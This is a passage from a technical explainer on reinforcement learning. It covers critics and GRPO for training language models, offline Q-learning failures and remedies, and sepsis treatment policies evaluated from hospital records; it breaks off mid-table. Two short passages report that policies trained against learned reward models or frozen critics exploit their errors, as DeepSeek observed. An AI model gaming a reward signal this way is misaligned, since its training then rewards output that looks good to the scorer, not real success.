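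Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO replaces the critic with the average score of nine fresh completions from each step. These averages were within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time. Nine completions can't give an average between 0.45 and 0.55, so most steps must have been close to certain success or failure. Everything else, including the settings tuned for PPO, stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of better value estimates. VinePPO reached higher accuracy on both sets of problems. It matched PPO's best result in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time for the small model, and in about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time for the large one.

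Fresh completions are harder to get when the model acts on something outside the text, such as a website that stores an order. Critics seem to work poorly there too. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tests PPO critics on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Their accuracy at picking the better of two actions fell towards chance as the end of the task got further away. In the mathematics experiments, the errors were larger near the end, but the critics ranked actions badly in both studies.

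### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and ordinary PPO can fail badly when used to train them. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a model with 32 billion weights on competition problems. Soon after training began, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced the failure to two common choices in PPO's setup.

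First, developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model. The reward model was trained to score complete answers, and it tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off early. The copied critic therefore predicts higher values as an answer gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. Suppose its prediction rises by 0.001 with every token. With λ at 0.95, a token far from the end receives 0.001 + 0.00095 + … ≈ 0.02 in undeserved credit, while the last few tokens receive almost none. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had larger advantages, and concluded that this pushed the model towards short answers.

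Second, with λ at 0.95, the final reward hardly reaches the early tokens. Its weight shrinks by 5% per token, so 100 tokens back it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The critic's training targets used the same λ, so for tokens far from the end, they consisted almost entirely of the critic's other predictions. The reward therefore spread back slowly through bootstrapping, over an episode thousands of steps long.

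Their method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on complete answers from a fixed policy, with the actual final scores as targets. During reinforcement learning, it keeps λ at 1 for the critic's targets but uses a lower λ for the policy's advantages. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, PPO solved 5.6% and VC-PPO 41.9%. (The paper's introduction gives 49.0%, which appears to come from runs with twice the limit.) With λ at 1 for both the critic and the policy, the score was 29.4%, so the noise added by removing the bias entirely outweighed the benefit.

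Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added a λ for the policy that depends on the answer's length, l:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

VAPO sets the policy's λ in generalized advantage estimation to 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. When each of VAPO's seven changes was removed in turn, performance fell most without the critic's initial training.

| Method | Score on AIME 2024 |
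|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without initial critic training | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO with a λ that ignores length | 45 |
| GRPO, no critic | 47 |
| DAPO, no critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Even with this formula, the final reward's direct weight on the first token of a long answer is about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths. The policy still learns which early tokens to produce almost entirely from the critic's predictions, so the gain must come mostly from better predictions. The test has only 30 problems, and some of VAPO's other changes come from DAPO, so the ten-point lead over DAPO doesn't cleanly measure what the critic adds.

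### GRPO: comparing answers instead of predicting scores

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no critic. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this saves a lot of memory and avoids the difficulty of training a critic when only the last token earns a reward. (In the VinePPO experiments, the critic for the model with 7 billion weights took up 112 GB.) GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each score $R_i$ with the others:

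$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. GRPO then updates the policy much as PPO does, with a similar limit on how much each update can change it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the first version, R1-Zero, each training step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each, and fixed rules scored the final answer and the format. Without a critic, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, and its answers grew much longer. Many developers copied the method, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several replications that used GRPO, including Skywork-OR1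 and DeepScaleR.

The drawback is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. If a solution of 1,000 tokens goes wrong at token 900, the 899 sound tokens before it receive the same −0.58 as the mistake. Averaging over many answers partly corrects this, because sound steps appear more often in correct solutions. But Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, which means that much of the credit and blame is noise.

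If all eight answers are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a serious problem on difficult questions and notes that DAPO removes questions for which every sampled answer is wrong. A good critic could still credit a promising step in a failed solution.

### Whether critics are worth training

The case for dropping critics is based largely on practice. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that recent reasoning systems, including those from DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, were trained without one. A critic is often as large as the policy, and training with a badly fitted critic can give worse results than training without one.

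Venkatraman and colleagues compared an ordinary critic with the group average on models with 4 billion weights, with λ at 1 throughout. The critic did better on Reasoning Gym, a collection of short puzzles, slightly worse on a test of predicting what programs do, and much worse on Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell at a time. To estimate the value of a half-filled grid, a critic has to determine whether any solution is still possible, which is most of what solving the puzzle requires.

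They then let the critic use information the policy didn't have, such as the solved grid. This is legitimate because the solution doesn't depend on which token the policy picks next, so using it in the baseline doesn't favour any token. With this information, the critic gave the best results on every task, with the largest improvement on Sudoku. On the task of predicting what programs do, the extra information was the other answers in the group and their scores, not a solution. However, the runs with critics used more computation than those without, and each result is an average of only two or three runs.

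Their other method, TETHER, uses a weighted average of the two baselines. If the other answers' average score is 0.25 with a weight of 0.6, and the critic's prediction is 0.6 with a weight of 0.4, the baseline is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.39. The critic's weight starts at 0 and rises during training as the critic's predictions improve. TETHER beat the group average on two of four tasks, matched it on one and still did worse on Sudoku.

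Long tasks strengthen the case for critics, because attempts take a lot of compute and vary in length. GRPO has to wait for the slowest answer in each group, and by then the policy may have changed. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains on one attempt per question as soon as it finishes, with a critic as the baseline. The critic is trained on much more data beforehand, updated twice for each policy update, and its attention layers are kept fixed. As in VAPO, λ depends on length, but here it preserves about half of the final reward's weight at the first token, far more than in VAPO.

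The method scored 29.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same protection against outdated data. The difference is 14 problems out of 500, and chance could explain much of it. The lead of about 4 points on each of four mathematics tests is more convincing. A version that used a running average of recent scores instead of a critic did worse. Hou and colleagues also report that their method helped train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion weights, so critics have been used beyond small experiments. But VAPO collapsed in their tests, which suggests that a way of training critics that works in one setting may not work in another.

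*FOCUS* (2026) combines a critic with VinePPO's fresh completions, generating them only where they should reduce the critic's error most. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches for information, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 55.4%, 7.2 points above the best of the alternatives, which included GRPO and VinePPO. Every method could generate the same amount of text per training step. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that a single pass through a network is too weak to judge a difficult partial solution, and proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value.

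These results favour critics for long tasks, but most come from researchers presenting a new critic-based method. The group average is still hard to beat when answers are short and take little computation to sample. Few comparisons use the same total computation for both methods.

### Choosing tokens by their Q-values

Like a deep Q-network, a language model has one output for each possible action, which in its case is a token. A designer could train those outputs to predict returns and always pick the token with the highest prediction. This could work badly with value estimates like those of the critics that PPO trains. In VinePPO's five-step test, an agent that chose its next step by those estimates would have chosen almost at random.

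Overestimation gets worse with more actions. An Atari game has at most 18, while many language models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. If all actions are equally good and their errors are independent, as Thrun and Schwartz assume, the maximum over that many estimates is too high by almost the largest possible error. With γ at 1, this bias doesn't shrink as it passes from token to token, so errors of up to 0.01 could raise an estimate by as much as 10 over 1,000 tokens, even if no answer can score more than 1. The real bias would be smaller because most tokens are plainly wrong in any given place, but the data would contain almost no examples of those tokens to correct a bad estimate.

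Implicit language Q-learning, a method from 2022, learns Q-values from recorded text and uses them to raise or lower an ordinary language model's token probabilities. The language model already gives most of the vocabulary very low probability, so the Q-values only have to distinguish among the plausible tokens.

### What carries over from DQN

PPO's critic lacks DQN's source of overestimation bias, which is taking a maximum over estimated action values. It learns the average score of answers the policy wrote. Those answers are usually recent, so training is only weakly off-policy, and if the targets use λ = 1, there is no bootstrapping. Two of the three ingredients of the deadly triad are then weak or absent. GRPO has no learned value function that could diverge.

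The problems with bootstrapping carry over to language models when λ is below 1, as the collapse on long answers showed. The difference between predicting returns well and ranking actions well also carries over. DQN could play Pong optimally with inflated values because it still ranked the actions correctly, while the critics in VinePPO predicted scores fairly well but got the ranking wrong.

The risk of choosing overrated actions also arises when a policy is trained to maximise a learned estimate. *Unlocking the Critic* does this deliberately, freezing a critic from an ordinary PPO run and using its predictions as the only reward, so training can continue without correct answers to check against. On mathematics problems with answers of up to 5,120 tokens, this method matched PPO with a real checker. But a frozen critic's errors are never corrected, so if the policy finds text the critic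 overrates, training rewards it for writing more of it. DeepSeek found that policies exploited learned reward models in this way during long training runs, so it scored R1-Zero's reasoning with fixed rules.

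## Learning values from data another agent collected

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of steps that another agent, a person or an older controller collected, and it can't act in the environment until training is over. No new experience corrects its value estimates, so it has the same problem as a policy trained against a frozen critic. This approach is attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as with robots or hospital patients. Q-learning often fails in this setting, even though it is off-policy and so seems well suited to it.

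### An error that the data cannot correct

Suppose state S leads to state T with no reward. In T, an agent can press a green button, which gives a reward of 1, or a red button, which gives 0. Either press ends the episode. The agent that collected the data pressed green in every episode. Suppose also that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learner's initial estimate for red is 3.

Training on the records moves the estimate for green to 1. No recorded step contains red, so if the estimates are stored in a table, the estimate for red stays at 3. The target for S uses the higher of the two estimates, so it is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, although no policy can earn more than 0.9 from S. After training, the agent presses red and receives nothing, and more recordings of green would not correct this.

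An online learner with the same estimates would press red on an early visit and receive a reward of 0. With a step size of 0.5, its estimate for red would fall to 1.5, and after a second press to 0.75, which is below green's value of 1. An online agent tends to choose the actions it overvalues, and the rewards it receives correct its estimates. An offline agent can't try those actions, so it gets no new rewards to correct its estimates.

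Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They proved that Q-learning with a table and a fixed data set converges to the optimal values of a different environment, in which any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate. In the example, the learner's values are correct for an environment in which red gives a reward of 3. With a table, the designer could set every initial estimate very low. The designer can't control a network's estimate for red in this way, because it depends on weights that keep changing to fit other actions and states.

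Overestimation bias makes the problem worse because the maximum favors actions that are missing from the data and that the network overrates. Double DQN doesn't reliably fix this, since its second network was not trained on data about those actions either.

Fujimoto and colleagues identify two more sources of error. If an action succeeds half the time but both recorded attempts succeeded, the learner will treat success as certain. A network also fits common situations in the data most closely, so its values are less accurate for rare ones, which a new policy may often encounter.

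### A learner that did worse than its data source

To test how serious the problem is, Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a predecessor of TD3. An offline DDPG agent learned from three kinds of data set:

- Everything a first DDPG agent did in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions.
- The experience of a first DDPG agent that was training at the same time, with less noise. Both agents learned from the same memory.
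- A million steps by an expert, which was a fully trained DDPG agent.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second case is the most surprising because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the offline agent did much worse in every trial. In the third case, the offline agent learned only from good behaviour but soon chose actions the expert would not have taken. An expert's records contain few mistakes, so the learner has little evidence that bad actions are bad.

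The researchers' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum only over actions recorded for the next state. In the button example, the target for S becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is correct. If the environment has no randomness and the data consist of whole episodes, the tabular version finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, which does at least as well as the policy that collected the data.

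With continuous movements, the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so the deep version, BCQ, trains a generative model to generate actions like those in the data. A second network adjusts each action slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ imitates the data if it generates only one action and doesn't adjust it, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with unlimited actions and large adjustments. Its targets use a weighted average of two critics' predictions, with more weight on the lower one. If the critics predict 10 and 14 and the lower prediction has a weight of 0.75, the average is 11.

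BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every test, including one in which the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time. Plain imitation did better on the expert data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found, however, that when the data came from a single mediocre policy, neither standard methods nor the existing offline ones outperformed that policy.

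### The tandem experiment

Fujimoto and colleagues' shared-memory test shows that passive learning can fail, but not which part of the algorithm is responsible. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) turned the test into a controlled experiment, training pairs of Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. The active agent played and filled the replay memory. The passive agent started from different random weights and trained on the same samples in the same order, but played only when the researchers tested it. The design follows Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled its own movements learned to see properly.

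The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from the same data that its twin learned from successfully. It did well in only a few easy games, including Pong. The paper shows the gap in learning curves but doesn't summarize it in a single number. After 100 million steps, the two agents' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

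Ostrovski and colleagues considered three explanations: bootstrapping from bad estimates, too little data about some actions, and a network that generalises wrongly to those actions. They tested these explanations mostly on four games, but ran some of the network comparisons on smaller control tasks.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the active agent's targets | No extra overestimation, but most of the performance gap remains |
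| The active agent explores more | Smaller gap |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action | Little change |
| It makes more updates on the same data | Worse performance |
| 10–20% of its data come from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| Half of its data come from its own play | No gap |
| It trains only the output layer and shares the rest | No gap |

In the first row, the passive agent still played badly even with targets from a network that plays well. This suggests that bootstrapping made the agent's errors larger but was not their main cause.

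The next results suggest that missing data causes the gap. With ε at 0.1 and 18 actions, the active agent takes each action it never prefers in only about one step in 180. More exploration adds examples of such actions, but randomness in the game does not. The passive agent's own play adds examples of the actions it overrates. Sharing most of the network with the active agent removes the gap because the passive agent then has less freedom to generalise differently.

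In a harsher version, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original and let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy began with a good policy and data from that policy, yet its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when it learned from whole returns, which involve neither bootstrapping nor a maximum. Its predictions became accurate for the recorded actions but wrong for rare ones, some of which it then chose. Comparing its predictions with the returns in the data would therefore have missed the collapse.

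### Conservative Q-learning

BCQ prevents the agent from considering unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent consider them but lowers their values. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error between the prediction and the target y:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

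The first term in the brackets is a smooth version of the maximum Q-value in state s. The second is the average Q-value of the actions in the data. The penalty is large when an action outside the data has a high value, and α sets the penalty's weight.

In the button example, the estimates are 1 for green and 3 for red. The smooth maximum is log(e¹ + e³) ≈ 3.13, so the bracket is 3.13 − 1 = 2.13. Gradient descent on the bracket lowers red's estimate and raises green's by equal amounts, while the squared error pulls green's back towards 1. Once red's estimate has fallen to −3, the bracket is only 0.02. The target for S is then about 0.9, and the agent presses green.

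Kumar and colleagues proved that a version of this penalty gives a lower bound. The learned Q-values, averaged over the actions the policy would choose, do not exceed the policy's true value in any state in the data. (An individual Q-value can still be too high.) The guarantee has several conditions:

- α must be large enough to outweigh sampling error. The more data there are, the smaller α can be.
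- The data must give every action some chance of occurring in each recorded state, an assumption the researchers make to simplify the proof. The button example violates it.
- The penalty must target the actions of the policy under evaluation. If the policy is still improving, it must change slowly.
- The main proof treats the Q-values as a table. The extension to neural networks relies on an idealised theory of how they train.

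Even uselessly low values satisfy a lower bound, so it matters how much the method lowers its estimates. Suppose the recorded agent faced a single decision and took action A 90% of the time and B 10%. In theory, the penalty lowers the value of a policy that always takes B by α × (1/0.1 − 1) = 9α, and that of one that always takes A by only about 0.11α. With α at 0.1, the reductions are 0.9 and about 0.01. If B is actually better by 0.5, the learning agent will still prefer always taking A to always taking B. The best mixture under this penalty takes B only about a third of the time. An action can be rare because it is bad or because the recorded agent never learned how good it was, and the penalty is the same in both cases.

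In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce this excess pessimism with multi-step targets. These targets draw the learned values towards those of the policy that collected the data, and this already discourages unfamiliar actions. Kim and Oh report consistent gains over one-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks. In robot control, designers apply pessimism by raising estimates of danger rather than lowering estimates of value.

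Kumar and colleagues compared average predictions with the returns the policies earned on three tasks. CQL's predictions were below the returns on all three, while the other methods tended to overestimate. CQL also did well on data that mixed good and bad behaviour. On a Hopper data set that combined random and expert play, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, while the best of the other methods scored 11.1.

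### When ordinary Q-learning works offline

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) found in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline learning can avoid these failures without a special constraint. They trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and saved all 50 million steps of each agent's experience, from nearly random early play to its final policy, as the DQN replay dataset. They then trained new agents on this dataset, with five times as many updates as the original DQN.

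In this table, 0% is random play and 100% is the fully trained DQN that collected the data, not a human tester.

| Offline agent | Median score | Games in which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with its original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

QR-DQN predicts quantiles of the return, as the Loon controller did. REM, which the researchers introduced, makes many value estimates and trains on a new random mixture of them at each training step. If two estimates are 10 and 14 and the random weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the mixture is 12.8. None of these agents had to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

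Variety in the data probably explains much of the difference from the tandem experiment. The passive agent in that experiment learned from the last million steps, which came from similar policies, while the offline agents had the whole history, including early play in which the agent tried nearly everything. But Ostrovski and colleagues found that giving the passive agent a larger memory mostly delayed its decline. Switching both tandem agents to Adam didn't close the gap between them either, although Adam made a large difference in the table.

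The choice of algorithm also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on robot tasks like those Fujimoto and colleagues used, offline TD3 beat the DDPG agent that had collected the data and performed about as well as BCQ. DDPG's failure offline is therefore weaker evidence against offline learning in general than it first appeared.

With a random 10% of the data, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched online DQN on most of the five games tested. With 1%, or 500,000 steps, their performance fell drastically. Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on the same small samples and found that its pessimism helped most when data were scarcest. With 1% of the data, CQL scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, against 384 for QR-DQN and 343 for REM. With 10%, it still led in Q\*bert but scored lower than REM in Seaquest and lower than QR-DQN in Asterix.

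For their favourable results, Agarwal and colleagues tested each agent in the real game at regular intervals and reported its best performance. They acknowledge that offline agents got worse after too many updates and that they used these tests to decide when to stop training. Someone who can't test a policy would have to choose the stopping point from the recorded data alone.

### Errors that build up over long tasks

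More data can fill gaps in a dataset, but it doesn't necessarily make learned values accurate over long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues trained offline agents on up to a billion steps of simulated robot behaviour. The tasks included moving eight cubes into place and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. To limit extrapolation error, the researchers removed goals that the data did not prepare the agent for and checked that the same kind of data was enough for easier versions of the tasks.

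None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. As the data grew, performance often stopped improving well below 100%. Using a network with 591 million weights helped on some tasks but was not enough to master them.

The researchers suspected that errors accumulate through bootstrapping, and tested this on a combination lock, a sequence of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They compared a DQN that bootstraps after one step with one that bootstraps after 64 steps, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The data covered all states and actions, so missing actions could not explain the results.

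As the lock got longer, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than the other agent's. Both agents had similar errors relative to their training targets, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true ones, and this gap grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower updates helped little.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give a simple formula for this growth. In a chain without randomness or discounting, let $e_t$ be the gap between the prediction at step t and the reward plus the next prediction. If the value at the end of a chain of H steps is known, the total error at the start is exactly

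$$\epsilon_0 = e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{H-1}$$

Suppose the gap between each value estimate and its target is 0.01, and the chain has 4,096 steps. If all the gaps have the same sign, the first estimate is wrong by about 41. If their signs are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. With targets that span 64 steps, only 64 gaps add up, so the error is 0.64 if the gaps have the same sign and typically 0.08 if their signs are random. A low training loss therefore does not show that the values at the start of a long task are accurate.

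Discounting limits how much errors accumulate, because an error's influence fades with distance. With γ at 0.99, the total can reach about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times the error at each step. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) analyses agents that treat h consecutive actions as one decision, which changes this factor to 1/(1 − γʰ). With five actions per decision, the factor falls to about 20, but the agent must commit to all five actions before it can react. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that learning values for short distances before the longer ones that depend on them also reduces errors, and that the benefit grows with the length of the task.

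Park and colleagues also tried shortening the task with a method called SHARSA. One policy proposes intermediate goals that resemble those in the data, a value function picks the best, and a second policy imitates recorded behaviour to reach it. The value function is trained with Sarsa, so its targets involve no maximum over actions missing from the data. Of the methods they compared, only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four. SHARSA also assumes that short stretches of the recorded behaviour are nearly optimal.

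When a good first action is followed by mistakes in the data, longer targets underestimate that action's value. Rainbow's three-step targets also have this weakness. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) avoids it by using recorded rewards mainly as limits on one-step estimates. Suppose an action's estimate is 3, but the rewards that followed it, plus the discounted value of the state the agent reached, add up to 4.5. If nothing is random, the best policy can do at least that well, so the method raises the estimate. If the sum were 2 because of later mistakes, this rule would not change the estimate. A second rule lowers later estimates that are too high to be consistent with earlier ones. In a random environment, a lucky run can push an estimate too high. The method beat one-step and multi-step targets in tests where agents could also collect new data, so those results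 don't show how it performs on recorded data alone.

Xu and colleagues worked with fixed records and used the critic to set the length of each target. A target continues through the next recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several candidates from a model of the recorded behaviour; otherwise, it bootstraps there. Their method outperformed one-step targets, fixed multi-step targets, and Abraham and colleagues' method on long robot tasks, although most of its targets covered only one or a few steps. The candidates resemble recorded actions, so the red button would rarely be among them. But if the critic overrates a candidate and so ranks it above a better recorded action, the target bootstraps from the inflated value.

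## Sepsis treatment policies learned from hospital records

Intensive-care records suit offline learning because they show what doctors measured, which drugs they gave and who survived, and because nobody may try untested doses on patients just to correct an agent's estimates. One much-studied application is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, doctors give fluids through a vein, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to keep blood pressure up. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, over 40% of patients in septic shock, when fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure, die in hospital, and the right balance between the two treatments is still debated. Too much fluid can harm the organs days later, so a dose has to be judged by its long-term result.

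### Two policies learned from the same database

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) trained a variant of DQN on MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care admissions in Boston. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used the same database for the AI Clinician, which stores its values in a table.

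| | Raghu and colleagues | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17,898 | 17,083 |
| Time step | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| State | 48 measurements | One of 750 groups of similar measurements |
| Actions | 25 dose combinations | 25 dose combinations |
| Reward at the end | +15 for survival, −15 for death | +100 for survival, −100 for death |
| Reward at other steps | Changes in organ failure and blood lactate | None |
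| Survival measured | In hospital | After 90 days |

The 25 actions combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level is no drug, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave.

Raghu and colleagues used a duelling Double DQN with prioritised replay, three components that Rainbow also includes. They limited the target network's outputs to between −20 and 20, which keeps the training targets from growing without bound.

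At each step before the last, the agent's reward is

$$r = -0.125\,\Delta_{\text{SOFA}} - 2\tanh(\Delta_{\text{lactate}})$$

with a further penalty of 0.025 if the SOFA score stays the same and is above zero. SOFA scores organ failure from 0 to 24, lactate builds up when tissues lack oxygen, and Δ is the change since the previous step. If SOFA falls from 8 to 6 and lactate falls by 1, the reward is 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77. A fall of 1 in lactate therefore earns as much as a fall of about 12 points in SOFA.

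The tanh function keeps a large change in lactate from dominating the reward, but it also lets the agent gain reward when lactate rises quickly and falls slowly. If lactate rises by 3 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next three, it ends where it began, yet the agent gains about 2.6 before discounting. A bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), described earlier, would not reward the agent for this rise and fall.

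The AI Clinician first sorts each patient's measurements into one of 750 states. It then counts how often each treatment in each state led to each next state, which gives a table of estimated transition probabilities. Finally, it applies policy iteration, which computes the value of every action under the current policy, switches each state to its best action, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The AI Clinician is model-based because it learns this table and uses it as its model.

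The policy learned by Komorowski and colleagues recommended more vasopressor and less fluid, on average, than doctors gave. They reported that its treatments had a reliably higher value than the doctors' treatments, and that in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched its recommendations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019), a survey, gives an estimated reduction in hospital mortality of 1.8% to 3.6% for Raghu's deep Q-learning approach. Nobody had treated a patient with either policy, so all these figures were calculated from records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way.

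### Importance sampling

Estimating a policy's value from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. It multiplies each patient's return R by a weight w and averages the results over N patients:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

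Here π_e is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded treatment, and π_b is the probability that doctors would. Suppose a patient's record contains two treatment decisions. The new policy would have made both with certainty, and doctors make them 50% and 25% of the time. The weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8, because doctors give this sequence of treatments to only one in eight such patients. If the new policy would have chosen differently at either step, the weight is 0.

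With enough patients and correct probabilities, the estimate is right on average, but the number of patients needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If doctors chose the policy's action 30% of the time at each of ten independent steps, about 6 in a million records would match it at every step. A database of 20,000 patients would contain an average of about 0.1 matching patients. Most such databases would contain no match and give an estimate of 0. If a database contained one match, that patient would have a weight of about 169,000. If that patient survived, for a return of 100, the estimate would be about 850, although no policy can be worth more than 100.

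Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns. But if only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome. The method is also biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the data grow.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the extent of this problem in practice. They learned a sepsis policy with 750 states from the same database and evaluated it on 3,855 patients it had not learned from. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Those patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay gives the doctors' choices fewer chances to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most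 common action matched only 167 patients.

One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never giving either drug above all others. The estimate for that policy came from patients whose doctors had given them neither drug, mostly because they were less ill.

### Estimates that rely on a model

A learned model of how patients respond to treatment can estimate a policy's value by simulation, even if no recorded patient's treatment matched the policy. These estimates vary less than those based on matching patients, but they can be far too optimistic. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, survival was worth 100 and death −100, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. With 21% mortality and stays of 13 steps, the doctors' policy was worth about 30. If every patient had survived, it would have been worth about 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. By the same formula, a value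 of 70 would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care after about seven steps.

Sparse data and the maximum over actions can explain much of this optimism. The AI Clinician has 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, and its patients provide roughly 246,000 steps, or about 13 per combination. Suppose all 25 treatments in a state have a true mortality of 22.5%, and 13 different patients received each one. The chance that at least one treatment has no recorded deaths is then 60%. An algorithm that selects the treatment with the lowest recorded mortality will pick that one, and the model will predict that every patient who receives it survives. Real patients are not spread evenly, so many combinations have even fewer records.

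Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance sampling to correct it. Raghu and colleagues used one, and it gave their policy a higher value than the doctors', but they warned that the result might not be reliable. Their policy picks only one action in each state, so once a doctor picks a different one, the correction has a weight of 0. The estimate from that point on is just the model's prediction, which is the same kind of learned value the estimator was supposed to test. If the model predicts a value of 10 for a patient and the first treatment doesn't match the policy's, the estimate for that patient is 10 whether the patient lived or died.

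They relied more on plots of mortality against the difference between the recommended and the actual dose. For patients with SOFA scores from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed. This is weak evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues obtained similar U-shaped curves for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most dose levels are tiny compared with the largest, so nearly any policy's recommendations are close to zero on the plot. A large difference then mainly means that the doctor gave a large dose, which doctors do when a patient is very ill.

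### What the doctor knew and the records omit

A confounder is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the records leave it out, a useful drug can look harmful. Suppose 200 patients have identical recorded measurements, but doctors can see that 100 of them are much sicker. A drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in the sicker group and from 10% to 8% in the less sick group. Doctors give it to 90 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others.

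| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 100 | 36.8 | 36.8% |
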